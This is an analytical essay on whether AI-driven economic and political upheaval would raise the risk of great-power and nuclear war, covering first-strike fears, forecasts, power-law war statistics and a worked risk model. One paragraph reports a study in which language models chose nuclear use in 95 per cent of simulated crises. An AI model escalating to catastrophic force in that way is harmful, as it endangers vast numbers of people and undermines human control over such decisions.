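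The argument is strongest for countries with large, well-hidden arsenals. It also assumes that states can respond in time. Disconnecting a computer is quick, but building a submarine may take years. If AI took only months to make a country's weapons much easier to find, the country could be vulnerable until its defences caught up. Fearon accepts that a rival's first-strike option may improve somewhat and that the resulting arms race could itself be dangerous.

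### When belief is enough

Fear of a disarming strike can cause a war even if such a strike is impossible. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they expect from the technology, whether or not they are right. Brundage relies on the same point in warning about a government that expects its deterrent to fail.

Even a partial improvement in first-strike capability could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 60 from retaliation if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither side attacked. Striking first would then make sense only if its leaders thought the chance of being attacked was above 60 per cent.

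Now suppose the leaders believe that AI tracking has reduced the loss from retaliation to 20. They would strike if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 20 per cent. The rival may fear such a strike and consider striking first too. This could happen even if the tracking works less well than the leaders believe.

Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely but sees more danger in this kind of mutual fear during an intense crisis. That limits the threat, because something else has to bring the two states close to war first. Even a loss of 20 could mean several destroyed cities, which few leaders would accept unless convinced that waiting was worse.

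In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), these mistakes contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Similar mistakes are even easier to make about AI, since nobody can count software the way they can count bombers.

### Who would make the decision?

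The AI Frontiers commentary mainly argues that people, rather than AI systems, would start a nuclear war. It responds to studies such as one from King's College London, in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The commentary argues that real leaders would not hand the most important decision of their lives to an AI system. An enemy might manipulate such a system by feeding it false information, and there are no past nuclear wars to train one on. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for AI to make nuclear decisions.

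The evidence suggests that governments do not currently want AI to decide on nuclear use, but they might not always resist automation if they feared losing their ability to retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if Soviet leaders were dead. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would have automatically passed launch authority to lower-level commanders, but people would still have fired the weapons.

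A commentary in AI Frontiers predicts that AI will make human decisions more dangerous by intensifying arms races, adding to miscalculation and leaving less time to think. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a missile attack. The commentary warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than 10. These dangers come from military technology and rivalry, so the remedies include better protected weapons and limits on hypersonic missiles.

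### When a frightened state is also in disorder

Domestic upheaval makes the fear of a disarming strike more dangerous, because measures that protect weapons from an enemy can make them easier for people at home to steal. Pauly and Sagan describe this problem in Pakistan. Warheads locked in a base and stored apart from their missiles are safer from theft but easier for India to hit. If the army mounts them on mobile launchers and sends them into the countryside, they become harder to hit but easier to steal. If an armed group in Pakistan attacked India, the army might disperse its weapons just when that group was most active.

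A government weakened by AI-driven upheaval could also struggle to pay for safer ways to protect its nuclear deterrent, such as submarines or more secure communications. It might instead give local commanders the authority to fire nuclear weapons, which costs much less. Delegating that authority would be most dangerous in a country where unrest had already made the commanders' loyalty uncertain.

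Disorder can also make false alarms more likely. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia's foreign ministry, but the confused post-Soviet bureaucracy never passed the message to the officers on duty. Russia's nuclear command system went on alert, and for several minutes some officials feared that an attack had begun.

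## How much the upheaval could add to catastrophic risk

If AI-driven upheaval doubled the yearly chance of a war between great powers for ten years, the chance of such a war over that decade would rise by about nine percentage points, on plausible assumptions. The chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover would rise by much less, perhaps by two in 10,000, though that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The doubling is also a guess, because nobody has measured how much economic upheaval changes the risk of great-power war. Upheaval might even lower that risk.

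### How often large wars happen

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. Most were small, but their sizes roughly follow a power law, which means that extremely large wars are rare but much more common than the size of a typical war would suggest. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset's estimate implies that a war that reaches any given number of deaths has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching at least ten times that number.

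Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of wars by deaths. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed. The simulations kept the real starting dates and drew each war's size at random from the historical sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62 per cent contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

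If the risk is constant, a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War has a 43 per cent chance of happening in any 100 years. But the simulations do not show that the risk is constant, because large wars are so rare that the calm after 1940 would have to last until about 2100 before this test could distinguish it from luck. Clauset concludes only that any change in the risk since 1945 cannot have been dramatic.

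### Is war in decline?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined, including war. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019). He told 80,000 Hours that he looked for a decline in war in three senses and found it in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War.

Much of the dispute is about what to count. Pinker relied partly on war deaths per head of population. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Braumoeller objected that this figure can fall simply because the population is growing. He preferred to count how often states risk war by using force at all. In National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*, Pinker answered that this method treats minor incidents like major wars. The US cruise missile strike on Sudan in 1998,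 for example, carried far less danger of escalation than the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The economist Michael Spagat finds Braumoeller fairly convincing on how often conflicts start but not on how large they become. Several papers have found that the distribution of war sizes changed around 1950, and Spagat complains that Braumoeller did not engage with them.

In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) agrees that wars between states did not become less frequent during the Cold War. He and his colleagues had found several wars after 1945 that the standard dataset missed. But he notes that there had arguably been no new interstate war since 2003, the longest such period since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that period in 2022.

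Great-power wars are too rare for any of this to settle how likely one is. Braumoeller thought that international orders, such as the alliances and institutions led by the United States, explain peace better than any long-run trend. If he was right, AI could affect the risk of war most by strengthening or breaking up those alliances.

### Forecasts of world war and nuclear war

The newest forecasts are more pessimistic than those of a few years ago. *Composite model* (2026), an anonymous web page, reports that in June 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a third world war by 2050 at 35 per cent. In March 2023 the figure was 20 per cent, for a war defined as one that kills more than 10 million people and involves countries with over 30 per cent of the world's economy or half its population. The page also cites professional forecasters who see a 20 per cent chance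 that China will invade Taiwan by 2030.

Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent. Haste does not explain the gap between the experts and superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on two surveys.

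The last column shows the constant yearly risk that would produce each forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | World war by 2050 | 35% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | 10 million nuclear deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million nuclear deaths before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 80,000 Hours | Any great-power war before 2050 | about 33% | 1.5% |
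| Metaculus, 2023 | World war before 2050 | 20% | 0.8% |

These forecasts are not independent, because forecasters read the same news and often each other's estimates. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, and forecasters who have been accurate on questions that close within a year may not be as accurate so far ahead.

### What great-power war adds to existential risk

Toby Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for a tenth of existential risk is at the high end. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the total risk over the next century at about one in six, which makes a tenth of it about 1.7 percentage points. *The Precipice* puts the risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1 per cent, so most of the 1.7 points must come from elsewhere. Ord reasons that a world without the threat of great-power war would cooperate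 better on other dangers and build fewer weapons.

80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. It puts the risk from nuclear weapons alone at about 0.01 per cent, a tenth of Ord's estimate. The high end of the overall range draws on Braumoeller's power-law model, in which any war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Fifty wars in a century would then carry a 1.5 per cent risk of extinction, which 80,000 Hours considers too high.

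That model assumes the pattern in past wars continues far beyond the largest of them. Killing everyone would take a war more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War. 80,000 Hours doubts that a conventional war could grow that large, because the logistics would be extremely complex and leaders would have strong reasons to stop fighting first. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that real distributions usually fall off faster than a power law at the extreme. It cites a study of solar storms in which a more flexible curve cut the estimated risk of an extreme storm to about a hundredth. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, conceded in a comment there that his earlier estimates for extinction-level wars were probably too high.

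Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and says that nuclear war is clearly a catastrophic risk but not an existential one. He considers both its likelihood and its consequences highly uncertain. One source of this uncertainty is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The resulting famine could kill more people than the explosions.

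### A worked example

The added chance of permanent collapse depends on five inputs:

added chance = [(1 − b)ᵀ − (1 − mb)ᵀ] × n × c

Here b is the yearly chance of a great-power war without the upheaval. The upheaval multiplies that chance by m and lasts T years. The part in square brackets is the added chance of war. The chance that such a war leads to large-scale nuclear use is n, and the chance that civilisation then collapses and never recovers is c.

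The illustrative values are 1 per cent for b, 10 years for T, 20 per cent for n and 1 per cent for c. The values of b and n are at least consistent with the forecasts. Over 20 years, they imply a 3.6 per cent chance of large-scale nuclear use, between the superforecasters' 1 per cent and the experts' 5 per cent.

| Multiplier (m) | Chance of war in 10 years | Added chance of war | Added chance of large nuclear use | Added chance of collapse, per 100,000 |
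|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | −4.7 points | −0.9 points | −9 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.3% | +8.7 points | +1.7 points | +17 |
| 3 | 26.3% | +16.7 points | +3.3 points | +33 |
| 5 | 40.1% | +30.6 points | +6.1 points | +61 |

Even a multiplier of 5 adds less than one chance in 1,000 of permanent collapse. The war itself is the more certain harm. A multiplier of 2 raises the probability of large-scale nuclear use by 1.7 percentage points. If such use kills at least 10 million people, that adds about 175,000 expected deaths, not counting those from conventional fighting.

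The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as above, with a multiplier of 2.

| Input | Range | Added chance of collapse, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of war | 0.5% to 2% | 9 to 30 |
| Multiplier | 0.5 to 5 | −9 to 61 |
| Duration | 5 to 20 years | 9 to 30 |
| Large nuclear use, given war | 5% to 50% | 4 to 44 |
| Permanent collapse, given large nuclear use | 0.05% to 5% | 1 to 87 |

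The chance of permanent collapse changes the final estimate most, by a factor of 100, yet it has the least evidence behind it of any input. It does not affect the chance of war, which depends most on the multiplier. The multiplier also determines whether the upheaval adds risk or removes it.

There are no good data for the multiplier. *Composite model* uses the same method, starting from about 1 per cent a year and multiplying by 3 to 6. It takes those multipliers from the investor Ray Dalio's theory that great powers rise and fall in cycles. If they applied every year until 2050, the chance of war would be somewhere between a half and three-quarters. This result mostly restates the theory, because it depends almost entirely on the multiplier.

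The example also leaves out every route to collapse except nuclear war. If Ord's 1.7 points were spread evenly over the century and rose in proportion to the risk of war, doubling that risk for a decade would add about 170 in 100,000, ten times as much as in the example. The same calculation with the range from 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 200 in 100,000.

### Why upheaval could make war less likely

AI could lower the risk of war if it made countries richer and more dependent on each other. Richer countries have fewer civil wars, which gives great powers fewer foreign conflicts to be drawn into. Trade may also discourage wars between states, because fighting a trading partner costs more. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of trade dependence reduces the risk of a deadly dispute between two countries by 32 per cent.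 If that held for great-power war, the multiplier would be about 0.7.

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that markets and wealth explain much of the peace that others credit to democracy. Modern economies run on skills and investment, which an invader cannot easily seize, so buying what a country makes is cheaper than conquering it. Open financial markets also help governments show resolve without fighting. Threats of war drive investors away, so a leader who keeps threatening war despite that loss is probably not bluffing. Once Gartzke accounted for development, open capital markets and shared interests between states, democracy no longer had a clear effect on peace.

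In 2011, Allan Dafoe corrected problems in Gartzke's analysis and found that democracy still predicted peace. His criticism is mainly about democracy, so markets may still matter too. A more serious difficulty is that rich, friendly and stable countries tend to trade and invest more with each other anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace is due to trade. The First World War also began when world trade was at a record high.

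Gartzke's theory does not clearly predict a safer world with AI. He argues that development makes countries less likely to fight over land but better able to fight far from home. AI could also reduce trade, for instance if countries replaced foreign call centres and programmers with their own AI systems. Dale Copeland has argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Export controls on chips give China's leaders reason to doubt that it will.

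AI might also help governments to learn what their rivals are doing. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay about a period in which AI automates scientific research, suggests that AI systems could inspect a country's weapons and confirm that it is keeping an agreement without revealing its other secrets. Rivals might also let an AI system they both trusted judge disputes and enforce a treaty, which would ease the commitment problem. But AI could equally help countries to hide their programmes, and the essay predicts that the dangers will arrive before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to use.

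### Why equal changes in risk do not cancel out

Someone with no idea how AI will affect the risk of war might think that a tenfold rise is as likely as a tenfold fall, and conclude that the two cancel out. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that they do not, because the present risk is low. If the yearly chance of war is 1 per cent, a tenfold fall removes 0.9 percentage points, while a tenfold rise adds 9. With equal odds of each, the average is

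(0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%

which is about five times the present risk.

The argument depends on how much AI could change the risk. If AI were equally likely to double or halve it, the average would rise only from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent. The argument also holds only if the starting risk is low. If the yearly chance of war were already 50 per cent, a tenfold fall would remove 45 percentage points, and no rise could add more than 50.

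For the same reason, a single best guess for the multiplier can mislead. Suppose upheaval has a 75% chance of leaving the risk unchanged and a 25% chance of multiplying it by 5. The most likely result is no change, but on average the chance of war over ten years rises by 7.6 percentage points.

### Why the routes cannot be added together

Adding separate estimates of the risk from job losses, state breakdown and shifts in power could count the same war more than once, because the same AI systems can cause all three in the same years, and one war can have several causes.

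Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of war is 1 per cent without any upheaval, 1.2 per cent with either mass unemployment or a sudden shift in power alone, and 2 per cent with both. When both are present, removing either one lowers the risk by 0.8 points. The two reductions add up to 1.6 points, but removing both causes would lower the risk by only 1 point.

Adding the two causes' separate contributions can also give too low a total. If either cause alone were enough to raise the risk to 1.9 per cent, removing one would lower it by only 0.1 points, and the separate contributions would add up to 0.2 points. Removing both would still lower the risk by 1 point.

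Published forecasts can lead to a different kind of double counting. People who forecast a world war in 2026 had presumably already thought about AI, so multiplying their 35 per cent by a further factor for AI-driven upheaval would count part of the effect twice. The starting figure has to describe a world without the upheaval, and no forecaster has been asked about that world. The 1 per cent in the example is an attempt at such a figure, based partly on centuries before AI existed.
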